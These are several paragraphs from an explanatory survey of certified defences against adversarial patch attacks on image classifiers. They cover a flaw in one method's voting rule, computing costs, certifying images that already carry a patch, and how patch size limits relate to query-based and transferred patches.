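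Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% for their own method, which needs only one round of masks, but its voting rule seems to let some patches succeed. Exactly $k$ masks fully cover each possible patch. If the predictions under different masks disagree, the program returns a class with exactly $k$ votes, or the majority class if there is none. Suppose there are 24 masks and $k$ is 6. The six masks that fully cover the patch each lead to a vote for the correct class. If a seventh mask covers enough of the patch to do the same, the correct class has seven votes and a wrong class can have the other 17. No class then has exactly six votes, so the program returns the wrong class. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with the figures for double masking.

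Certification takes a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one RTX 3090 to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with their method, and they report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. These times work out to 2.4 to 2.9 seconds per image. In everyday use, the program above runs the network 36 to 666 times per image. A camera with 30 frames per second would therefore require 1,080 to about 20,000 runs per second.

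These certificates apply to clean images, but a system in use cannot determine whether an image already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the test used by PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can never certify an image on which a patch has fooled the underlying classifier, even when the defence recovers the right answer. Their own method combines up to four masks to certify such images. It certified the right answer for 24.8% of ImageNet images on which a 32-pixel patch had fooled the classifier. The trade-off was a certified accuracy of only 39.5% on clean images.

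The size limit makes certified defences more useful against patches made with queries than against transferred patches, which usually have to be larger. The 20-by-20-pixel patches that Croce and colleagues made with queries cover 0.8% of an ImageNet picture, well within the limit. The toaster patches of Brown and colleagues, which were transferred, rarely worked on an unknown classifier unless they covered at least about five times the patch area in these ImageNet tests.
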